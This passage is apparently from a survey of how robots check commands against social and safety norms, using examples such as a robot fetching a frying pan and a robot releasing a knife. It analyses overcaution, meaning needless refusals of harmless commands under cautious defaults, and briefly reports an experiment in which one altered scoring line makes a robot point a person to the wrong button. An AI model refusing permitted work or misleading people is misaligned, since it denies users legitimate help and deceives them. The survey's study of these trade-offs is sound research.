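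EvoPlan learns movement rules from human behaviour and enforces them before the robot moves. It recovered formal traffic rules from driving records, and people's preferences from recordings of them steering a robot by remote control.

Its division of labour is a disadvantage when no plan passes. Jackson and colleagues' solver can prove that no acceptable plan exists within the steps it considers, and it can identify the norms responsible. Repeated failures by a language model show only that it has not found an acceptable plan, so the robot could wrongly tell somebody that a harmless request is impossible.

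Language models can also help write the formal rules that are not learned from data. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) surveys systems that translate written safety instructions into logic. One of these systems, the Safety Chip, produces formulas in linear temporal logic, which Kasenberg and Scheutz also use for norms, and checks a language model's plans against them. According to the survey, many such systems still need people to review and correct the formulas, and the results can vary with the wording of the prompt.

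The errors can be hard to spot. A natural translation of "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry" is ¬inKitchen U floorDry, which reads almost the same as the English. But in standard temporal logic, this formula also requires the floor to become dry at some point. If nothing in the robot's model of the world dries floors, every plan breaks the rule, even staying in the hall and doing nothing.

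## How far ahead the robot should look

All of these designs check an action before it starts, but they look different distances ahead. Under DIARC's 2015 rules, the robot considers only the goal that someone has just stated. With the planner that Jackson and colleagues connected to DIARC, it considers every step toward the goal. Kasenberg and Scheutz's system considers an endless future and the probability of each possible event in it. A robot that looks further ahead can catch more problems, but it has to know more and may take longer to respond to a command.

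### Fetching a pan that somebody is using

Suppose Ana is sitting at the kitchen table and tells a robot, "Bring me the frying pan." She has authority over the robot. Tom is at the stove, frying onions in the pan. Even if an engineer has written norms against all four of the outcomes below, the designs differ in which ones they would catch:

| What could go wrong | Check on the goal | Check on the whole plan | Policy for an uncertain future |
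|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the pan while Tom is using it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The burner stays lit with nothing on it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Tom steps back into the hot pan as the robot passes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A child touches the pan after Ana receives it | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the model includes the child |

The 2015 rules miss all four because the robot tests only the state "Ana has the pan". The engineer could add a rule that fetching a pan from a lit burner is unsafe, but the robot would then refuse when it could have waited for Tom to finish. The 2022 version of DIARC also tests the commanded action. If it had a rule that using something somebody else is using is improper, it would leave the pan with Tom, but it still wouldn't account for the burner.

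The burner makes the order of the robot's actions matter. According to Jackson and colleagues, DIARC without a planner mostly takes whichever actions can serve its goal immediately. A robot with one arm might therefore lift the pan and then have no hand free to turn off the gas. The planner could instead have the robot ask Tom for the pan, turn off the burner, lift the pan, and carry it to Ana. But as in the washroom plan, each action has a single known result, so the planner assumes that Tom will say yes and then stay still. Its constraints also apply only until the last step, which leaves Ana with a hot pan in front of her.

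A policy also covers the case in which Tom says no. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Tom will step back into the pan as the robot passes behind him. Kasenberg and Scheutz give injuries a weight of 40,000, so passing him carries an expected penalty of 2,000. If keeping Ana waiting has a weight of 1 per step, waiting forever carries a penalty of only 100 at their discount factor. The robot therefore waits for Tom to move, and if he never does, Ana never gets the pan. Someone also has to supply the 5% estimate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

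### Simulating outcomes instead of matching rules

Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory build robots that simulate each action they might take and compare the results, instead of starting from a list of norms. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says this approach is more practical because a robot can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. DIARC already stores obligations and prohibitions, which suggests that simple duties are not so hard to build. But simulation has an advantage in the kitchen, because nobody has to write a rule about carrying hot pans behind people as long as the simulator can predict the collision and the software scores a burn as harmful.

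Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their mechanism a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats this cycle:

1. It loads the current positions of the robot, any people and any hazards into a simulator.
2. It simulates each candidate action and predicts what will happen to everybody.
3. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
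4. It applies a rule to the scores and passes the preferred actions to the controller.

They illustrate the scoring with a person who is walking towards a hole in the ground:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
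| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Here it moves right and bumps into the person, which a plain ban on colliding with people would have prevented. Comparing outcomes lets the robot accept a small harm to avoid a large one, and this is the best argument for doing it. But under the rule as written, the robot ignores its own danger whenever its possible actions differ at all in how dangerous they are for the person, so it would drive into the hole to spare somebody a danger of 1.

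#### The trials with one and two people at risk

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was virtual, and other e-pucks that could not detect it stood in for people. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot, about 600 times faster than real time. Since the engine started a new cycle every half second, it could simulate about 300 seconds per cycle. The researchers used this time to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. If they had looked 100 seconds ahead, they could have compared only three actions.

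When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one other robot, acting as a proxy for a person, headed for the hole, the first robot left its own route and moved into the proxy's path. In every run, the proxy's collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

The third trial had two proxy people, both heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time, both 9% of the time, and neither about 42% of the time (14 runs). In the failed run that the paper describes, the engine gave neither person priority, and the robot tried to rescue both until it was too late to reach either. The successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes made the engine detect one danger first, and the robot went to that person.

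Looking further ahead would probably not have fixed this, since the robot had already detected both dangers. It needed a way to pick one and stick to its choice, but the engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair reason not to build in a preference for one kind of person, but a weaker reason not to choose at random between two people in identical danger, since both can die if the robot hesitates.

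#### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, generalized the idea. They start from a common three-layer robot controller, whose layers handle long-term goals, tasks and movements. They add a fourth, the Ethical Layer, which evaluates proposed actions from the other three and can select or block them. Because the Ethical Layer is separate, engineers can inspect and formally verify it without examining the whole robot.

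The layer can judge a goal by working out the movements it would require and simulating them. For Ana's order, it could start with "fetch the pan" and still detect that the robot's arm would pass close to Tom. The simulation needs models of the robot's controller, the world and the person. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the person to be the hardest part, but they think a limited one would be enough for a robot with a limited job. They cite a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is while it lifts them.

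Vanderelst and Winfield also draw on psychology. According to the simulation theory of cognition, people think by mentally rehearsing actions and their effects, using the same brain processes as when they act. This is weak support for building robots the same way, because a robot does not have to reason like a person to behave well. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves say that they designed their simulation module by analyzing what it had to do, because cognitive science had not worked out how people run such simulations. They offer the method as a supplement to logic.

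Two Nao robots took part in the experiments, one with the Ethical Layer and one as a proxy person. Vanderelst and Winfield used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test case: protect people first, obey orders second, and protect yourself third. They ran four experiments with the same code and plotted five trials of each:

- The robot's initial goal was a dangerous place, and nobody had ordered it there. It went to a safe place instead.
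- The proxy person ordered it to the dangerous place. It obeyed.
- The proxy person walked towards the danger. The robot intercepted it, although this meant going closer to the danger itself.
- The proxy person ordered the robot elsewhere and then walked towards the danger. The robot intercepted it first and carried out the order afterwards.

In the second case, DIARC's 2015 rules would have given the opposite result, because they allow a robot to decline any order that might harm it.

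The layer simulated at most five destinations about once a second. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the number small to avoid delays, pointing to research in which people seemed to consider only two or three strategies at a time. For each destination, the software predicted where both robots would end up and calculated how safe each would be:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance from the dangerous place in metres. Safety is about 0.08 at the place itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the proxy person ends up within about 36 cm of the danger, where safety is 0.75 or less, the score equals that person's safety. Otherwise the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it follows its orders, with more weight on the orders.

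This formula does not always put the person first. If a rescue required the robot to ignore an order and end up at the dangerous place, the rescue would score below zero. Letting the person come to harm always scores above zero, so the robot would not attempt the rescue. In the experiments, it could stop the other robot without both ignoring an order and ending up at the dangerous place.

### What a simulation leaves out

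Predicting an outcome does not settle whether the outcome is acceptable. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a game in which a proxy for a person had to choose the correct one of two buttons. The robot had the correct answer and could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one. In the original version, it pointed to the correct button whenever the proxy headed for the wrong one. Changing one line of the scoring code made the robot go to the correct button, even if this blocked the proxy. A different change to the same line made it point to the wrong button. All three versions predicted outcomes in the same way and differed only in how they scored them.

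So a robot that simulates outcomes still needs norms, and an engineer has to put them into the scores. In the case of Ana's order, taking Tom's pan might not injure anyone, and a simulator of bodies and objects would predict a smooth handover. The robot would detect a problem only if its scores penalized taking things that people are using, or if its model of Tom could predict his annoyance.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combine the two approaches in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Their ethical layer uses a simulation to predict what will happen and a belief-desire-intention program to reason about the results. Since that program consists of explicit logical statements, engineers can log its reasoning and check it formally. Separating prediction from reasoning seems better than combining them in a single score, because an engineer can correct a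 norm without changing the simulation.

#### Errors in the model

In the button game, the robot's model assumed that the other player would always go where the robot pointed. The 2014 engine assumed that people keep walking in a straight line. Even the e-pucks did not quite do this, but the engine corrected for it by restarting its predictions from their latest positions every half second, and the predictions became more accurate as the robots got closer together.

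Frequent updates help a robot that is already moving more than one that has to answer Ana before it sets off, because that answer depends on its first prediction. A ten-second prediction might cover lifting the pan but not the walk to the table, and by then Tom could be anywhere in the kitchen.

The experiments also made the robots' task easier than it would be at home. An external system tracked everyone's position, and the 2014 robot had a fixed model of its surroundings, so it could not respond if they changed. The proxy person in the 2017 experiments walked at about 3 cm per second and stopped whenever the other robot came within half a metre, but a cook watching the onions may not notice a robot at all. Winfield told Elektor that a practical ethical robot was still a long way off, and listed accurate sensors among the unsolved problems.

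#### Where the side effects end

Even with a more accurate simulator, the robot would have to decide how far ahead to look. After it hands over the pan, Ana might put it down on a plastic tablecloth, or Tom might start again with a pan that is too small and spill hot oil. Scheutz and colleagues call the general problem of deciding whether to carry out a request "AI-hard", meaning roughly as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. A full check would have to cover long-term effects, risks to uninvolved people, and the different ways the task could unfold. Some of these would create new conflicts between norms, and the robot could not foresee all of those conflicts.

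Any limit on the search is therefore partly arbitrary. A fixed number of seconds is simple to program, but it is the same whether the robot might drop a spoon or a pan of oil. It would make more sense for the robot to look further ahead before actions it cannot undo. Driving to the stove commits it to very little, but once it has lifted a hot pan, it has to put the pan down somewhere.

### When the person will not wait

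Scheutz and colleagues suggest that a robot running DIARC could simulate a commanded task as well as its knowledge allows, then tell the person what might fail, how likely each failure is, and what it has assumed. They had begun to develop algorithms for this self-assessment. The robot might tell Ana that it will probably succeed, with a 1 in 20 chance of spilling oil, provided that Tom stays where he is. Ana can then ask Tom to stand aside, which makes up for what the robot cannot predict. But self-assessment mainly covers whether the robot will succeed, so the robot could still take a pan that it should have left alone.

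They also point out that people often want a robot to act immediately and will not wait for it to work through complicated possibilities. They do not test this or say how long people would wait. The Bristol robots needed only half a second to a second per cycle, which few people would mind, but those robots had one hazard and a handful of objects to consider. For a robot that runs out of time, Scheutz and colleagues offer three responses:

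- It can refuse if there is any chance that the action will violate a principle.
- It can tell the person that it did not have time to consider everything.
- It can ask whether it should think further before it acts.

A robot that always refused when in doubt would be little use in a kitchen, where almost every job carries some risk of a burn or a cut. Refusing when in doubt makes sense only for serious harms, and then the robot needs a threshold, such as the one Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights provide.

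The robot is being honest when it admits that its check was incomplete, and Scheutz and colleagues argue that such openness will increase people's trust. But the warning doesn't help Ana much if the robot can't say what it left out. It also goes to the wrong person, since Ana wants the pan and Tom may get burned. Asking Ana whether to think longer has the same problem, because she could choose to save a few seconds and leave Tom at risk. When the risk falls on somebody else, the robot should warn that person too, or finish the check whatever Ana prefers.

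If the drive to the stove takes ten seconds, the robot could also use that time to simulate the rest of the job, as long as it finishes before it lifts the pan. Ana would get a prompt "okay", but the robot might have to take it back, much as the robot on the table agreed to walk forward before its sonar detected the edge.

### Measuring what foresight is worth

Researchers could measure the trade-off between foresight and delay by giving one robot several versions of the same check. One version would check only the goal, another the next action, and another the whole plan, while others would simulate 10 or 60 seconds ahead. Volunteers would give the robot household commands while somebody else worked in the same room, with a cold pan marked as hot. Some commands would be harmless, and others would lead to a violation at a known point, such as the first step, the fourth step, or a minute after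 the robot had finished.

For each version, the researchers would record how many violations the robot caught, how many harmless commands it refused, and how long it took to answer. They would also need to record what people did while they waited, such as repeating the command, overriding the robot or fetching the pan themselves, because even good predictions can't prevent violations if people bypass the robot.

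Longer checks take more time, so the experiment would have to separate the effects of the delay from those of looking further ahead. In some trials, the robot could run the short check and then pause for as long as the long check would have taken. If people were as likely to bypass the robot in these trials as in those with the long check, the cause would be the wait and not the additional refusals. The researchers could also compare a silent pause with the second and third responses that Scheutz and colleagues suggest. Norton, Gautam and colleagues (2022) propose metrics for how well a robot assesses its own proficiency, how it communicates that assessment, and how well people understand it. These metrics could help show whether people understand a warning that a check is incomplete.

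The results would show how many more violations the robot catches for each extra second of checking. If nearly all of the serious ones could be found by checking the plan, a planner would be enough for that kitchen. If many came from people moving unexpectedly, the robot would need a simulation or a policy, and its designers would know how many seconds it could take before people stopped waiting for it.

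## Commands and situations the rule-writer did not foresee

A robot that searches further ahead still judges what it finds by the norms it has, so a longer search does not help when no norm covers the case. Designs differ in what the robot does then. In Jackson and colleagues' planner, an act that no norm mentions adds no constraint, and in Kasenberg and Scheutz's system it carries no penalty, so both robots go ahead, whereas SocialBot refuses. The method that compares an act with stored scenarios does not detect that a case is missing, because one scenario is always the closest.

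### Five ways to fall outside the rules

Engineers call a system brittle if it works on the cases its makers anticipated but fails abruptly on others. Hand-written norms are brittle in at least five ways, and small changes to the 2022 knife demonstration can illustrate each one. The knife rule has four conditions, raised(A, arms), holding(A, knife), infront(A, Y) and human(Y). When all four are met, the robot infers that releasing the knife could harm Y. The cases below are illustrations worked out from the published rules, not experiments.

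| Failure | Change to the scene | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | It is holding a drinking glass | Drops the glass |
| Missing exception | The knife is made of rubber | Refuses to let go |
| Misrecognised context | The only person nearby is a child at its front left corner, whom the software labels "beside" | Drops the knife |
| Unmodelled effect | The person says "lower your arms" | Swings the knife down past the person |
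| Unmatched word or object | The vision software labels the knife "cleaver" | Drops the cleaver |

The glass passes the check because the rule covers only knives and no other published rule concerns falling objects. An engineer could broaden the rule to cover anything that might hurt somebody by falling, but the robot would then have to distinguish dangerous objects, such as a tin of tomatoes, from harmless ones, such as a sponge.

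The rubber knife causes the opposite mistake. The robot classes it as a knife, all four conditions hold, and the robot won't return the prop to an actor rehearsing a play. Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 rule about the table's edge has a slot for exceptions, but the published knife rule has none. The same gap would affect an ordinary handover. If somebody reaches up, grips the handle of a real knife firmly and says "let go", the robot should let go, but none of the four conditions concerns who else is holding the knife.

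In the child's case, the rule may be good and the input wrong. The software has to decide where "in front" ends and "beside" begins, and it may have labeled a child who was in front of the robot, and could be hurt, as beside it. If the child really was beside the robot, the label was correct but the rule was too narrow, since a falling knife can bounce. Someone who saw only the accident could not tell whether the robot needed better perception or a better rule.

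Lowering the arms moves the blade through the space where the person is standing, but the rule covers only harm from releasing the knife. The original demonstration by Scheutz and colleagues has the same gap, since the robot raised its arms while holding the knife in front of a person.

For the rule to cover the cleaver, the robot needs only the fact that a cleaver is a kind of knife and a way for the rule to use that fact. The same problem can arise with verbs. The rule applies to the action "release object", so if the robot has a separate action for tossing things, the rule doesn't cover "toss me the knife".

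Four of the five changes lead the robot to do something dangerous, and only the missing exception makes it refuse. Engineers are more likely to hear about the refusal, because the robot gives its reason and the person can complain. The robot doesn't report that a rule about glasses is missing, so the gap goes unnoticed until a glass lands on someone. If engineers correct a norm base mainly in response to complaints, they will therefore probably add exceptions faster than prohibitions.

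### What each default costs

When the robot can prove neither danger nor safety, it has to assume one or the other, and DIARC has used both defaults. The 2015 rules by Briggs and Scheutz require proof of an obligation but assume that an act is safe unless the robot can prove danger. The robot therefore refuses a harmless order to sit down from a replacement nurse if nobody has recorded her as its superior. But it obeys a recognised supervisor who tells it to walk into a hot stove if nobody has written a rule about hot stoves, unless its sensors stop it. The 2022 rule for walking backward requires proof of safety instead, while the knife rule in the same system still assumes safety unless the robot can prove danger.

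Invented figures make the costs easier to compare. Imagine a household robot that receives 1,000 commands, of which 50 are harmful. A permissive version acts unless its rules prove danger, and a cautious version acts only if its rules prove safety. Each version's rules miss the same share of the cases they ought to cover:

| Share of cases missed | Permissive robot: wrongful acts | Cautious robot: needless refusals |
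|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 |
| 20% | 10 | 190 |
| 50% | 25 | 475 |

Let h be the share of commands that are harmful, m the share of cases that the rules miss, W the cost of a wrongful act and R the cost of a needless refusal. The average cost per command is then m × h × W for the permissive robot and m × (1 − h) × R for the cautious one. The cautious robot does better when

W / R > (1 − h) / h

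If 5% of commands are harmful, caution is the better default when a wrongful act is more than 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. The share of missing cases, m, cancels out, so writing more rules helps both robots but does not change which default is better unless one kind of rule is easier to write than the other. If the cautious robot's rules missed twice as large a share as the permissive robot's, the threshold would rise to 38.

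A serious burn easily passes either threshold, and a coffee stain probably passes neither. This supports setting the default separately for each kind of action, as Olson and colleagues recommend. But somebody has to classify the actions in advance, and nobody will have classified an unforeseen one. DIARC can also learn new actions from spoken instructions, so the number of unclassified actions can grow while the robot is working. It would be reasonable to treat a newly taught action cautiously until somebody has classified it.

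A cautious robot can still act wrongly, because its proof that an action is safe may omit exceptions. A robot whose rear sensors detect walls but not stairs could conclude that the way behind it is clear, back up, and fall down the stairs. Needless refusals can also do harm. If the robot refuses to fetch an inhaler because it can't prove that the medicine is safe, the harm from refusing (R) may be as large as the harm from a wrongful act (W).

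### What the developers say

Kasenberg and Scheutz think it "infeasible to equip agents with all relevant norms a priori" in any nontrivial human setting. This is one reason they want robots to learn norms from spoken instructions, ideally after hearing each one once, though their own method still needs every formula and weight beforehand. They describe human norms as a large network at several levels of abstraction that does not form a consistent set of principles, so even a complete list would contain conflicts.

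Scheutz and colleagues consider the general problem of judging requests "AI-hard" and call DIARC's current methods "very limited". In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz expected that matching a human's ability to judge when to accept a request would remain an open problem for the foreseeable future. Olson and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to list every exception in advance.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that symbolic approaches to norms work only in simplified environments, because people have to translate each norm into logic by hand. They were testing language models as an alternative, so they had a reason to stress this weakness, but the developers' own statements support much of the criticism. Still, a robot with 50 good hand-written prohibitions may be safer than the same robot with none, even if the list can never be complete.

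### Giving the robot a narrower job

One response is to give the robot only one task, so that its designers may be able to foresee nearly everything people will ask of it. No study in this literature tests the idea directly, but SocialBot comes close. Olson and colleagues limited it to sharing everyday preferences and avoided more sensitive subjects such as politics, as their research ethics protocol required. Within those limits, they could generate test dialogues for every type of norm conflict that their theory distinguishes, which would not be feasible for a general household robot.

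A robot with a narrow job accepts fewer commands, but it can still meet situations its designers did not foresee. For example, a robot that only wipes tables may have no rule about releasing knives. If somebody leaves a knife on the table, the robot may push it over the edge onto a toddler, even though its designers expected the command "wipe the table". SocialBot avoids most surprises of this kind because it has no body and operates in a chat window. A fenced-off work area could give a robot similar protection, but a care robot has to work close to people.

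The job also has to stay narrow. Each time somebody teaches the robot another action, the job widens and the original norm base covers a smaller share of it. Restricting the job therefore works well for a robot with fixed abilities in a controlled place, but it is less suitable for DIARC, whose developers want people to be able to teach it new tasks by talking to it.

### Writing norms once and grounding them in each setting

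Many norms stay the same from place to place while the people and objects change. Customers pay before they take goods away, whether the shop sells batteries or bread. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) use this regularity to separate a norm from its local details. They borrow the term "institution" from the social sciences, where it means roughly the rules of the game in a society.

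An institution in their framework has four parts: roles, actions, artifacts (the objects involved) and norms. A norm applies a qualifier such as "must", "must not", "at" or "before" to statements made of a role, an action and an artifact or second role. A trading institution includes these two:

- must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm))
- before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods))

None of these terms names a real person or thing. A separate description of the setting, called the domain, lists the actual agents and objects, the available behaviours, and which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. A grounding connects the terms to the domain. In the published example, the buyer is a Nao robot, the seller is a person called Sally, the form of payment is cash, the goods are a battery, and the action "pay" becomes the behaviour "give".

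The software first tests whether the grounding is admissible, meaning that every agent with a role can carry out that role's obligations and that each role has the right number of agents. It then tests whether a sequence of events adheres to the norms. If the Nao gives Sally cash and she gives it the battery, the sequence passes. If she hands the cash back instead, the sequence fails, because the seller has to give the goods, and cash is not goods in this grounding.

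Tomic and colleagues also ran a children's game with real robots. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each one, while a catcher chases the runner. One robot could follow another player but could not drive to a chosen letter, so it could only be the catcher. A second robot was the runner at first. To let a child be the runner instead, the researchers changed the role grounding but not the norms.

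The knife rule could work the same way. The abstract norm might be that a holder must not release a hazard above a bystander. For a particular kitchen, the engineer would ground "hazard" to knives, cleavers and glasses, and "release" to both dropping and tossing. This would fix two of the five failures, the missing rule for glasses and the unmatched cleaver. The same grounding would also apply to every other norm about hazards, such as one against leaving them within a child's reach, whereas rewriting the knife rule for each new object would change only that rule.

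But someone still has to supply the grounding, and Tomic and colleagues did so by hand in both examples. If nobody grounded glasses as hazards, the robot would not treat them as hazards, and the admissibility test would not catch the omission because it covers only obligations and the number of agents in each role. The test would catch a failure to ground "payment", since the buyer would have nothing to pay with. The framework therefore protects better against missing groundings for obligations than for prohibitions, which are the norms that a pre-execution check uses most.

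The 2018 version also gives each agent only one role. In the knife demonstration, the person who gave the command was also the person in danger, so the robot would have had to treat her as either the instructor or the bystander. In a follow-up, *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) let one agent have several roles. They use norms to reward a learning agent and aim to carry what it learns from one domain to another without retraining. They assume that every grounding is admissible.

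Recognising which institution is in force remains unsolved, and the framework treats it as a separate problem. Two people with a ball, for example, might be playing football, basketball or tennis. Several institutions can also apply together, as when children playing a game at school must follow the school's rules too. Tomic and colleagues left the relations between institutions to later work. The rubber knife is a case of this kind, because during a rehearsal the norms of the theatre and those of the kitchen classify it differently.

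### Borrowing general knowledge

In computing, an ontology is a store of concepts and the relations between them, such as the fact that a cleaver is a kind of knife. Engineers who connect a norm base to a large ontology don't have to write all these facts themselves. SocialBot uses NextKB, which comes from OpenCyc, the open-source part of Cyc, a decades-long project to record common sense in logic. NextKB divides its contents into separate compartments called microtheories, so the software can reason about one person's beliefs without mixing in another's.

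This is what the robot needs for the cleaver. It could also help with the glass if the ontology recorded that glass breaks and that broken glass cuts, and if a norm referred to cutting people rather than to knives. However, when Olson and colleagues prove that their rules resolve conflicts correctly, they assume that the necessary background knowledge is present. This is a large assumption, since Olson had to enlarge the existing knowledge base to test his moral axioms.

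General knowledge can also make needless refusals more common. If the ontology contains the rule that knives are sharp, the robot will treat a rubber knife as sharp unless somebody has recorded the exception. The more the robot can infer from the word "knife", the more of its conclusions will be wrong for a rubber one. An ontology also can't identify the object in the robot's gripper.

A language model is a newer source of the same kind of knowledge, as in the Soar agent that Lindes and Skiker designed. Such a model needs no hand-written entry for each object, but a robot that has the knowledge may still fail to use it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested household robots that run entirely on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Six recent models from the leading companies succeeded in 70% to 86% of the 100 simulated episodes about safety. Their mistakes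 included leaving broken glass on a counter, missing the danger of electrical appliances in water, and serving alcohol to somebody whose medication restricted it. A norm base could have covered each of these familiar hazards with an explicit rule.

The models did about as well when the benchmark gave them the house rules. In 100 episodes with a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year, the same six models succeeded 77% to 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues then reversed some of the norms, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Of 57 successes under the original norms, 56 remained successes after the reversal. So these models can apply a stated norm that contradicts custom, which is encouraging for a design that keeps its norms explicit and uses a language model to match them to the scene.

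### Asking a person

A robot that can't determine whether to drop a glass could ask a person. Asking would help with the rubber knife, where one answer from a trusted person would be enough. But the robot has to detect that it needs help. Under the permissive default, it can't detect a missing rule, because it fails to prove danger and carries on, just as it does when an act is harmless. Under the cautious default, it can detect that it has failed to prove safety. Asking therefore works better as an addition to the cautious default than as a substitute for it.

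Asking also takes up people's time. In the invented example above, a cautious robot whose rules missed half of the harmless cases would ask 525 questions per 1,000 commands, 475 about harmless commands and 50 about harmful ones. People asked that many questions may start saying yes without thinking, which would bring the wrongful acts back. The robot could ask less often if it stored the answers, but it would then have to decide what each answer covers. "Yes, you can drop it" might apply to this rubber knife, to all rubber knives, or to anything the speaker is ready to catch.

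The most common safety failure that Kim and colleagues observed was a robot trying to handle an emergency beyond its abilities without getting help from a responsible adult in the house. These robots had no hand-written norm base, so the result does not show how often DIARC would ask for help, but it suggests that designers should make asking an explicit step instead of relying on the robot's general good sense.

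The nearest person may be the wrong one to ask whether an action is all right. In one of the safety episodes, a young child called Lily mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. The robot could not rely on her judgment, and refusing her would leave the cup within her reach. It passes only if it moves the cup away. Neither default would lead it to do that, since both determine only whether it may carry out a command.

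Sensible adults may also disagree, so a robot that asks one person gets only that person's view. That is fine when the question is whether the robot may use her mug, but less so when the action poses a risk to everyone in the room.

### Tests on situations the rule-writers had not seen

The obvious way to measure brittleness is to test a norm base on cases its writers did not prepare. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test of a hand-written norm base, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. The DIARC demonstrations and SocialBot's dialogues all used cases the researchers had devised, although Briggs and Scheutz called in 2015 for more open-ended evaluations.

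Researchers have run tests of this kind on other abilities. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a cognitive architecture for an agent that plays Monopoly while an outside team changes the game. The outside team hid the changes from the agent's developers, who in turn hid their methods. The team introduced more than 20 changes of each of three types, and the agent adapted well. *NovelGym* (2024), by Goel, Wei and colleagues including Scheutz, presents a general environment in which researchers can introduce novelties and compare how different kinds of agent adapt.

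Success at detecting changes in Monopoly may not carry over to norms. In Monopoly, an agent can notice that the game has changed when a move has an unexpected result. A robot that takes someone's mug without permission gets the result it predicted, so it cannot tell from the outcome that it has done wrong.

Two recent benchmarks test agents on norms they have to work out for themselves. In *NormGym* (2026), a language model joins a simulated community with a hidden norm and sees how others behave and what public markers appear when somebody breaks the norm. For each of the benchmark's 50 norms, the agent faces three episodes in the café where it learned the norm and three in an unfamiliar layout. In every episode, the task conflicts with the norm, so the agent can't comply by luck.

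*NormAct* (2026) has 550 scenarios in which an agent can reach the same goal by respecting an unstated norm or by breaking it. It compares agents that receive no guidance, a broad prompt, or explicit guidance. This design would also suit a hand-written norm base. If the robot gets a scenario right only after explicit guidance, the norm base is probably missing a norm.

A direct test could combine these methods. One team would write the norms for a kitchen robot, and a second team, without seeing them, would alter ordinary kitchen scenes in each of the five ways from the knife example. The researchers would count wrongful acts and needless refusals separately for each kind of change, because a robot that refused every command would commit no wrongful acts but would be useless. They could then repeat the trials with a random tenth of the norms removed, then a fifth, to see whether the robot's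 behaviour worsens gradually or suddenly.
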